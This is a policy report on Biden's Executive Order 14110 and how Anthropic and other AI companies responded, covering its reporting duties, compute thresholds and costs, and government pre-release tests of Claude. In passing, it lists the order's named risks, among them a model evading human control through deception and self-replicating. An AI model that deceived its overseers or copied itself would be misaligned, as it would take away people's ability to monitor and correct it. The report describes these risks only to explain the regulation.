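# Anthropic's response to Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI

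## What did Executive Order 14110 require of AI developers?

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects ranging from biological weapons to housing discrimination, and it was the first US order to place duties directly on the companies building the most powerful AI models. Anthropic, one of those companies, publicly welcomed it within days. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

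Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, develops the Claude family of language models. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it built the first Claude between 2021 and 2023. By the summer of 2023, the White House counted it among the country's seven leading AI companies.

On 21 July 2023 Biden brought those seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) together to announce eight safety promises, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models before release, by trying to make them fail or cause harm, and to bring in outside experts for some of that work. They also promised to share information about risks with governments, publish reports on what their models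 could and could not do, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs. The promises had no legal force. Promises about particular models covered only systems more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then released, according to the full text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies intended all the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration was already drafting an executive order.

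### The tasks for agencies

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It cannot make new law, and it can bind a private company only where Congress has already given the president that power. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) therefore consists almost entirely of tasks for agencies, many with deadlines. The reporting duties on AI developers take up less than one of its 36 pages in the Federal Register.

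Biden assigned most of the work on testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes technical standards. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. By the same deadline, it had to write guidelines for developers to red-team their own models and start an initiative on evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do, with a focus on capabilities that could cause harm in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools, which had to cover at least nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. Biden also directed the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives academic researchers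 computing power and data.

NIST's guidelines, which were to have "the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", were not binding on developers. They mattered to companies mainly through section 4.2, which required developers to hand over test results and made NIST's red-teaming guidance the standard for those results.

### Section 4.2, step by step

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he compared this use of the act to wartime mobilisation and the development of COVID vaccines. The government used a more modest power in the act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Setting out its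 legal reasoning in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, and that more powerful models could improve those products. It argued that the government therefore needs to know which companies are developing such models, how reliable the models are, how well their developers protect them from attack, and what an adversary could do with them.

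The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that important sections of the order exceeded the president's authority, because Congress had confined the Defense Production Act to "national defense" and earlier administrations had used it for tangible supply and production crises. That objection has some force against using the act to regulate AI in general. It seems weaker against a demand for information, since the act explicitly provides for such demands. The choice of statute probably helps explain why section 4.2 requires only reporting.

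Two groups had to report. The first was companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model, so the duty could begin before a model existed. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that

- is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels);
- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
- can be put to many different uses; and
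- performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: automating powerful cyberattacks, evading human control through deception, and helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with such capabilities met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to block dangerous requests.

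The order also required any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Model developers had to describe any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what they had done to fix any problems those tests found. Until NIST produced the guidance, they had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. All four have close counterparts in the July 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to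 give significant attention to biological and cyber risks, tool use, and models copying themselves. The fifth item on the July list, societal risks such as bias, has no counterpart in section 4.2.

So for Anthropic and the other six, the kinds of testing were familiar. What changed was that the government could now demand the results.

Section 4.2 gave the government little power to act on developers' reports. Its requirements were weaker than Biden's description at the signing, when he said the order would make companies "prove" their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used", with "rigorous independent test results". Neither 4.2(a) nor 4.2(b) required this, and a developer needed no licence to train or release a model. The section set no score a model had to reach, did not require outside testing, and gave no official the power to delay or block a release. Before NIST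 issued its guidance, the section did not even clearly require testing, since the reporting duty covered tests "that the company has conducted". A company with alarming results would have complied by reporting them in full.

The rest of section 4.2 concerns cloud computing. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and to make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities. These provisions rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and applied to developers only as customers of cloud providers or resellers.

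### The thresholds and what they cost

A definition that turns on what a model could be modified to do is hard to apply to a model nobody has trained yet. Biden left it to the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and to update them regularly. Until it did so, three numbers applied:

- For models in general, the compute threshold was 10^26 operations, counted over the whole of training. An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication.
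- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower.
- For computing clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines at a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster figure is fairly consistent with the general one. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

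Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out in March 2024 what this meant in money. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, started from the H100, then the latest AI chip from Nvidia, which can perform about 2 x 10^15 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that some labs use for training. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, so he assumed 40% efficiency:

- 2 x 10^15 x 0.4 = 8 x 10^14 operations per second for each chip
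- 8 x 10^14 x 3,600 = 2.88 x 10^18 operations per hour
- 10^26 / (2.88 x 10^18) = about 34.7 million chip-hours
- 34.7 million x $2 per chip-hour = about $69 million

Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", and got about $104 million. His estimate was higher for the older A100 chip. At 60% efficiency and 80 cents an hour, he got $119 million before any allowance for failures, and the same allowance would bring that to nearly $180 million. These figures cover only the computing for one model, not salaries, data or the smaller experiments that come before a large run.

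Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, though he expected some would. But at the same prices, a run at the lower threshold for biology, 10^23 operations, would cost roughly $100,000, which is within reach of a small biotechnology firm.

### How far the duty reached

Biden gave Commerce 90 days to put the requirement into effect. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

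The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", and a survey is a single request, so in September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau by email of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter, and could stop only after seven such confirmations in a row. The bureau estimated that the rule would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year and promised to keep their answers confidential.

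The proposal kept the main threshold and changed the other two:

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 Gbit/s, one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |

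The bureau's summary of what developers had to report also included a category that does not appear in section 4.2(a), "other information" on the safety and reliability of models or on risks to national security. The bureau could therefore ask companies about topics that Biden had not listed.

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version before Trump revoked the order about three months later. If it did not, the reporting requirement never got beyond its interim form, and the January 2024 survey is the only time the government is known to have collected information from model developers under it.

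Few companies would have had much to report. No model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order in late 2023. Almost a year later, the bureau still judged that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", and it estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The order was aimed at the next generation of models, which is why it covered plans as well as finished systems.

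That next generation needed less computing than many outsiders assumed, at least at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to a Twitter clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations alone can miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

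If the order and its interim threshold had survived unchanged, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without crossing that threshold. The duty might still have applied to some of them. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong thread, pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Commerce also had standing instructions to revise the threshold.

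## What did Anthropic say and do while the order was in force?

Anthropic's first public response came from Jack Clark, who posted on X on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order. He wrote that "such a heavy emphasis on testing and evaluating AI systems seems good", and added that "you can't manage what you can't measure". The Washington Times (2023) quoted the post, paraphrased Clark as saying that several aspects of the order were likely to be helpful, and counted him among people who were "cautiously optimistic".

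The Washington Times and Quartz quoted the same line from Clark, and neither included any reservation from him or any remark about reporting to the government. The Quartz article may help explain why people credit Anthropic with praising both testing and reporting. It described the order as pushing companies to test their systems and report the findings, then quoted Clark in the next paragraph. Clark's words were about testing, but a reader could easily take them as approval of both.

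The day after the signing, the White House (2023) published a long page of praise for the order. Its section for industry leaders has no statement from Anthropic. The absence probably means little, because the company did not publish its own statement until 5 November.

### The statement of 5 November 2023

Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) covers three events from one week: the order, a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7 group of rich democracies, and the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Three paragraphs are about the order, and the first mostly describes what Biden signed.

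In the second paragraph, Anthropic said it was "encouraged" by new work at NIST, "in line with our previous calls". It named the evaluations of model capability and safety, the generative AI companion to NIST's risk framework, and a plan to extend the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's guidance on writing secure software, to frontier models. In the third paragraph, Anthropic welcomed the NAIRR pilot. It said it had supported NAIRR since the company's founding and also supported the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the programme in law.

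Anthropic also wrote in the post about the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which had just become the AI Safety Institute and whose staff were already privately testing models from Anthropic and other labs. Anthropic called this the most technically sophisticated work it had done with any government, and hoped for more like it. It also noted that NIST would write red-teaming guidelines and host an American counterpart to the UK institute, and suggested in brackets that NIST should get more money. The suggestion was fair, because a president can assign work to an agency by executive order but only Congress can appropriate the money for it.

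The post also discussed regulation in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken at Bletchley about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for tightening safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic hoped the policy could be a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative to regulation". But it did not say which regulation it wanted, or whether the order provided any of it.

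### Where the praise came from

Anthropic had used Clark's line about measurement six months earlier, in April 2023, when *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) argued for more NIST funding because "it's hard to manage what you can't measure". The company described the ability to measure AI systems as "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation".

The accompanying memo, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), asked Congress for $15 million and 22 staff positions above NIST's 2023 level for AI work, which would double the staff. Those totals included the $5 million and roughly 11 positions that NIST was already requesting, so Anthropic was adding about $10 million and 11 people. By Anthropic's reading of past budgets, Congress had not fully met NIST's AI request since the 2020 budget submission. NIST had asked for an extra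 $25 million for 2021, but its request had since fallen to $5 million.

Anthropic wanted NIST to use the money to catalogue existing evaluations, check whether they were scientifically valid, design better ones, and develop standards for finding vulnerabilities and for disclosure. Anthropic also proposed that NIST run a central, voluntary testbed for language models, based on the agency's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which compares face recognition software from different developers. Companies could use the testbed to catch risks before release and to see how their systems compared with the best available.

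Much of the April proposal resembles what Biden later told NIST to do, so Anthropic was praising the part of the order closest to its own lobbying. Its November aside about funding repeated the half of the proposal that the order could not deliver. Anthropic made the same case in *Red teaming and model evaluations*, part of a policy response to the UK government, where it wanted NIST to take "a more central role" in testing.

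Clark conceded to VentureBeat in April that it was "a little weird" for a leading AI company to lobby for a government agency's budget. He argued that without the funding, AI measurement would be "solely driven by industry actors", since they were the ones spending money on it. He also said the plan "doesn't require anything too wild".

Two months after its April proposal, Anthropic asked the government for mandatory rules, including one very like the duty it later left out of its November statement. If the modest April proposal were all Anthropic had said on the subject, it would be reasonable to suspect the company of trying to avoid regulation, because the proposal put measurement before rules in a field where measurement will never be finished.

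### The missing reporting requirement

The 5 November statement does not mention the reporting requirement or the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The omission is surprising because the requirement was in section 4.2, the part of the order that could bind Anthropic directly. It is unclear from the statement alone whether the company disliked the requirement, thought it unimportant or had other things to say in a short post.

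An earlier document makes dislike the least likely of these. In June 2023 the company answered a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within the Commerce Department. In Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), it asked that developers pre-register large training runs with their home government before starting them. The registry would be confidential, with legal protection against public disclosure and theft. A developer might have to give:

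- the model's size and type, and the total computing power;
- the intended completion date;
- a safety plan and risk assessment;
- procedures for monitoring and halting the run; and
- the names of the responsible team members.

Anthropic thought the exact cutoff needed more research, but offered 10^26 operations or higher as "a plausible bar for now". Biden chose the same figure less than five months later. It is unclear whether his staff took it from Anthropic.

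On testing and enforcement, the company's proposals went well beyond what Biden ordered:

| | Anthropic's comment, June 2023 | Section 4.2, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Register before training starts | Report current and planned training |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations or higher, for now | More than 10^26, until Commerce changed it |
| Test results | Companies deploying AI must disclose methods and results, confidentially if necessary | Developers must report red-team results |
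| Testing by outsiders | Compulsory before release of advanced systems, once enough good testers exist | Not required |
| Dangerous models with inadequate safeguards | Halt deployment and notify regulators | No power to stop a release |

Anthropic also suggested that the government explore a registry of advanced AI chips, on-site or remote monitoring of developers, and penalties for those that broke the rules.

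In the same comment, Anthropic expressed reservations that could apply to section 4.2. It warned that broad rules based mainly on computing power were "likely to be either over- or under-inclusive", because thresholds quickly become outdated and computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. It preferred rules triggered by dangerous capabilities, but accepted the 10^26 threshold as a stopgap while better evaluations were under development. It also wanted the government to limit any compulsory disclosure to the minimum, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help a hostile state.

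These reservations do not amount to opposition. The order combined the two approaches by basing its definition of a dual-use foundation model on capabilities and setting a temporary compute threshold that Commerce could revise. Anthropic might have had complaints about the details, but it raised none in November.

Anthropic had asked for a similar reporting duty in its June comment, before section 4.2 existed, but said nothing about the one Biden imposed. The omission therefore doesn't show that Anthropic rejected reporting in principle, nor does the June comment amount to an endorsement of section 4.2. Any account of the company's motive is a guess, but the most likely explanation is that it used a brief post to promote the NIST work and NAIRR because both still needed money from Congress, while the reporting requirement could take effect without the company's help.

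### Comments and testimony in early 2024

In December 2023, NIST (2023) requested information to help with its new tasks, covering the evaluation and auditing of AI capabilities and its guidelines for red-teaming. Anthropic, which had praised this work, filed a comment on the day of the deadline, 2 February 2024, according to NIST. NIST lists more than 200 submissions, including comments from most of the other large AI developers.

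Four days later, on 6 February, Clark appeared before two subcommittees at a joint hearing, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (2024). The other witnesses came from the National Science Foundation, a national laboratory and two universities. His subject was NAIRR, and his argument rested on what it costs to train a frontier model. Clark (2024), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, gave these estimates, based on Anthropic's own spending and on published research:

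| Period | Cost of training one large or frontier model |
|---|---|
| Before 2020 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 2020 | $1 million to $5 million |
| 2021 and 2022 | $10 million to $20 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | $50 million to $100 million |

Anthropic had trained systems in all the ranges since its founding, Clark said, and he thought it possible that someone would train a $1 billion system towards the end of 2025 or later. A university could afford the first row of that table from ordinary research funds. It could not afford the last. (The figures also put the April 2023 request in proportion: the extra $15 million for NIST was less than a third of the cheapest frontier model in the bottom row.)

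Clark anticipated the reply that companies could just give academics access to their models. Anthropic already did this, free or at a discount, and he described three difficulties. Each query costs the company money, training researchers to get good results takes staff time at a small firm, and Anthropic has to choose which projects to support with no good way of knowing whether the safety research it favours is the best use of its models.

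He therefore wanted a public programme to do the choosing and the training. He also said NAIRR should build the infrastructure for American academics to work "at the same scale as industry", including by hosting openly available models and studying the safety of large systems. For comparison, he cited Britain's £300 million commitment to its own research resource and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's call for Canada to spend the equivalent of $750 million on a large AI system.

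Anthropic had some interest in the outcome, since a well-funded NAIRR could become a customer or at least train researchers to use its models. But Clark was also asking Congress to pay for public systems that could rival the industry's, and to give scientists a reason not to join companies like his. Anthropic was one of the pilot's 25 non-governmental partners and provided model access for research on climate change.

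Clark did not mention the executive order in his written testimony, although the order had led to the pilot. He endorsed the CREATE AI Act and called for investment in the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and NIST. Like the statement in November, the testimony supported the parts of Biden's programme that would build up public research and testing.

### Reporting in 2024

Clark discussed the reporting requirement the following month, in the post on his personal website where he calculated the cost of reaching the threshold. He wrote that anyone who trained a model with 10^26 operations would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". He said the same of Europe's lower threshold of 10^25, and his only clear criticism was that the European threshold would cover more companies than regulators expected. He neither endorsed nor opposed the American requirement.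 He advised that governments would need to hire people who could interpret the test results they received.

Anthropic developed frontier models, so it was an obvious candidate for the government's January 2024 survey of AI developers. There appears to be no public record of whether it received or answered the survey.

Anthropic had another chance to comment in September, when Commerce proposed a permanent rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The evaluation group METR and the US Chamber of Commerce were among those that commented before the October deadline. Anthropic has no known comment. It may have filed one without publicising it, but on present evidence it passed up its clearest chance to say what it thought of the reporting duty.

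### Government tests of Claude

Anthropic was meanwhile giving the government access to its models, which section 4.2 did not require. On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, the testing body set up within NIST after the order, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release.

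*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding. Clark told MeriTalk that the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", and that this would help Anthropic find and reduce risks. According to NIST, the agreements built on Biden's order and the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

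Section 4.2 required developers to report the results of their own tests, so officials had to rely on whatever each developer had chosen to measure. The memorandum let government scientists run their own tests, but only with Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could have withdrawn, or released a model regardless of what the testers found.

The first published results came from an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after NIST announced the agreement. The US institute and its UK counterpart both examined the model during a limited period before release. They covered four areas:

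- biological capabilities;
- cyber capabilities;
- software and AI development; and
- how well the model's safeguards worked.

Officials called this a joint evaluation, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that each institute had run independent tests. MLex put "joint" in quotation marks for that reason in the title of *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Separate testing helped because two teams with different methods are less likely to miss the same thing. The institutes' own engineers, scientists and subject specialists ran the tests, and NIST said they gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release. The public did not see the findings until 19 November, four weeks after the release.

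Some of the results were uncomfortable for Anthropic. When testers gave Claude bioinformatics tools, software for analysing data such as DNA sequences, it could match human experts on some biology research tasks. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* highlighted this result and weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The centre found "significant shortcomings" in both areas and called the questions they raised "alarming". But it is an advocacy group that wanted stricter AI policy, and skill at research tasks is some way from the ability to help someone make a weapon. The weakness in the safeguards is harder to dismiss, and it supports Biden's decision to define a dual-use foundation model by what it could do, regardless of any safeguards its developer had added.

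The order's reporting requirement probably did not apply to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since the Commerce Department thought that few if any models had yet passed the compute threshold. If the model was below the threshold, the government got its information about the model because Anthropic had agreed to the tests.

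## How did Anthropic's response compare with those of other AI companies?

None of the seven companies that made the July 2023 commitments, including Anthropic, appears to have mentioned the reporting requirement in its first response to the order. Anthropic differed mainly by naming programmes it liked, while most of the others expressed general approval.

Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* includes statements from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong*, Jones (2023) quoted an email from an OpenAI spokesperson to Fortune. The start-up Inflection AI briefly discussed the order in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. Meta does not seem to have published a statement about the order.

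| Company | View of the order | What else the company stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Another critical step forward" | The July commitments, the G7 process, cheaper and better government services |
| Google | Still reviewing it | Its own existing practices, better government services |
| Amazon | No direct verdict | Helping its customers carry out the order |
| OpenAI | Thanked Biden and his administration for their leadership | Spreading AI's benefits to all Americans |
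| Inflection | Welcomed it in one clause | The G7 code of conduct |
| Meta | No known statement | Warned against premature regulation that week |
| Anthropic | Encouraged by the new work at NIST, welcomed the NAIRR pilot | More money for NIST |

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the clearest endorsement of the order. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was more guarded. He was confident that Google's practices would "align with" the order's principles, which implied that Google would have little to change. Amazon's spokesperson supported responsible AI development rather than the order itself.

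All three companies sell cloud computing, so they also faced the planned rules on reporting foreign customers who train large models. None of them mentioned those rules in the remarks Fox Business printed.

OpenAI's email named no provision of the order, and it came from a spokesperson, not from Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Inflection's post is the closest in form to Anthropic's, since both companies covered the order and the G7 code together, but Inflection's was nearly all about the code. It listed and supported all eleven of the code's voluntary actions, including a call for companies to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, with governments among others. Inflection published the post the day Biden signed the order, but did not comment on the order's compulsory reporting.

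Two senior people at Meta publicly criticized the push for AI regulation around the time the order was signed. Speaking before the Bletchley summit, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called public fears about AI a "moral panic" and warned against premature calls for regulation, Fortune (2023) reported on 1 November. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, had accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", meaning that they were trying to bend the rules in their own favor, according to Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*. LeCun posted this the weekend before the signing, so he was criticizing the companies' lobbying rather than the text of the order.

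The friendly statements may not show everything the industry thought. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Republicans and industry saw the compulsory disclosure as overreach at the time. If so, some of the companies that did not mention the requirement in their statements may have disliked it. This is less likely to be true of Anthropic than of the others, because Anthropic had asked for a similar requirement in June.

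### The White House list and the trade groups

The list of supportive statements that the White House published on 31 October quotes only two of the seven companies, Microsoft and Google. It leaves out Anthropic, as well as OpenAI and Inflection, which had both responded warmly on the day of the signing.

Several of the businesses on the list stood to gain from the provisions they praised. Digimarc, which sells digital watermarking, welcomed the order's guidance on watermarking. Nine AI security companies and groups issued a joint statement in favour of developing "cutting-edge innovative solutions" to AI threats.

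The list also reported people's comments selectively. It included the US Chamber of Commerce's appreciation for the order's priorities on skilled workers, coordination within government and faster standards, but left out two complaints from the Chamber's fuller statement, which appeared in Fox Business. Tom Quaadman, who ran the Chamber's technology centre, warned that short deadlines could limit outside input and lead to ill-informed rules. He also told agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission not to treat the order as "a license to do as they please".

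NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, was much harsher. Its vice-president, Carl Szabo, called the order an "AI red tape wish list" that would keep new competitors out of the market and expand federal power, Axios reported. Yet the same three companies also belonged to industry groups that welcomed the order. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, praised the NAIRR pilot and the provisions on the workforce and cyber defence.

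A large company can belong to several associations and does not have to agree with everything they publish. The order also covered far more than frontier models, so a company could like the work on AI standards and still worry about what the Federal Trade Commission might do about competition. A company that wants good relations with the White House can also issue a polite statement of its own and deliberately leave the complaints to its trade association, though nothing shows that Amazon, Google or Meta planned it that way. Axios expected their real positions to become clearer as agencies carried out the order.

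It is unclear which trade groups Anthropic belonged to in 2023. Axios did not name it as a member of NetChoice, and no evidence so far links it to any group that attacked the order.

### The argument over the compute threshold

Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning research division and teaches at Stanford, made the best-known case against the threshold. In a post on 31 October, Ng (2023) objected to the use of the Defense Production Act, which he thought distorted AI by treating it as a security matter. He also opposed basing a threshold on computing power. As computing gets cheaper, he argued, small companies without compliance departments would eventually cross a threshold meant for large ones, and governments tend to make reporting requirements more burdensome over time. Ng wanted the government to regulate applications, such as a medical product built on a model, and not the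 underlying technology. He conceded that the order was not yet stifling start-ups or open source, but thought it was a step in that direction.

His first prediction depends on how fast prices fall and whether officials update the threshold. By Clark's figures, a training run at the threshold cost very roughly $100 million in early 2024. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would still cost about $3 million ten years later. Many more companies could afford that, but Commerce would have had years to raise the threshold.

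Raising the threshold to spare small firms would also let more capable models through, because developers learn to get more capability out of the same computing power. That is why most of Anthropic's 2026 models could stay below 10^26 operations. But keeping the threshold where it is or lowering it would catch more small firms. No single number can both spare small firms and cover capable models for long, which seems a more serious problem with the threshold than the burden on anyone in 2023.

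Ng's second prediction, that requirements would grow, was somewhat more accurate. Commerce's 2024 proposal required more of large developers than the order had, although it was looser in a few places.

Regulating applications would work well for a product like a diagnostic tool, which has a seller and a known purpose, but less well for the dangers section 4.2 addressed. Someone who uses a general model to help make a biological weapon has not built an application that a regulator could inspect beforehand. However, a small specialised system can be dangerous with so little computing power that it falls below the general threshold. Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher who endorsed Ng's post, gave the example of a gun mounted on a robot dog and aimed by simple image-recognition software. Rules on applications and reports on large models could cover different risks, so a government could sensibly have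 both.

Ng was still worried about a week after the signing, writing in The Batch's *OpenAI Empowers Developers, AI Risk in the Spotlight* that the White House and the summit's participants were making rules that might limit open source. He was much friendlier to a later White House order, under which developers of frontier models share them with the government voluntarily. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) called that order "a reasonable compromise" and accepted that AI systems able to find software vulnerabilities posed a legitimate risk. He probably objected more to the compulsion in Biden's order, and where it might lead, than to officials learning what a model can do.

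### Did the order favour large companies?

Two open letters addressed the concern about open source, which in AI usually means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can run or modify it. *An update on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Mallesons, describes both. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, released a statement warning that hastily adopting the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. Its signers included people at OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta, so some employees of the companies that would supposedly benefit shared the concern.

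The other letter went to Biden and criticised the order directly. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, dates it to 3 November 2023. The signers included people from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, and the AI companies Mistral and Hugging Face. They argued that the order would raise barriers to entry and let a few large technology corporations "capture the market". Many signers worked for or invested in companies that released open models or competed with the largest developers, so they had commercial interests of their own.

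Others put the charge more bluntly. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called the order regulatory capture in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published in Hardcore Software. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Biden's AI executive order slams small entities* (2023) described the order as an early Christmas present for Altman and argued that it would hurt small firms that fine-tune open models (train them further for their own purposes).

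Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford favour openness in AI and are sceptical of licensing, yet in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* they judged the order good news on balance. The rules they feared most were licences for developers and liability for what other people do with a model. They argued that serious enough liability would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because a developer cannot control a model once anyone can download it. The order contained neither rule. It asked Commerce to consult on the risks and benefits of open weights before the government proposed any policy, and every open model released by then was well below the order's reporting threshold.

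They also disagreed with what the Washington Examiner piece said about fine-tuning. They thought a company that cheaply modified an open model would not have to register the result, and they considered this a weakness of the requirement because fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. They doubted that any threshold fixed in advance could predict how risky a particular model would be, and they expected some developers to train models just below the line. Anthropic had raised a similar doubt about thresholds in June. Still, they thought the reports taken together could give the government a better picture of the risks.

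Even Engine, an organisation that speaks for start-ups, conceded in *What's in the AI executive order* that the thresholds were far too high to affect them, though it still worried that the order could lead to regulatory capture. The critics' remaining argument is that once the government has a register of large models, a later administration could turn it into a licensing system. Narayanan and colleagues accepted that this could happen, but thought officials could also use the register in ways compatible with openness.

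### How well the charge fits Anthropic

LeCun had named Anthropic in his accusation, and the company had lobbied. Platformer credited Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei with pushing "early and loudly" for regulation, and concluded that the government was regulating the industry largely on the industry's own terms. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, replied to LeCun that governments should act before the dangers arrive. That is a reason to regulate, but it doesn't settle whether the companies were acting out of self-interest, because a sensible rule can also benefit the companies that asked for it.

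Complying with Section 4.2 cost too little to keep competitors out, because any company that could pay for a training run at the threshold could also pay for the reporting. Commerce later estimated that its proposed permanent rule would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected at most 15 companies to be above the thresholds, which works out to about 333 hours each. Even at $200 an hour, each company would pay about $67,000 a year, or 0.1% of Clark's lowest estimate for a single training run at the threshold. If only five companies reported, the share would be about 0.3%.

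The order required almost nothing immediately, so welcoming it was easy for every company on the list and earned some goodwill in Washington. This also weakens the case for giving Anthropic much credit.

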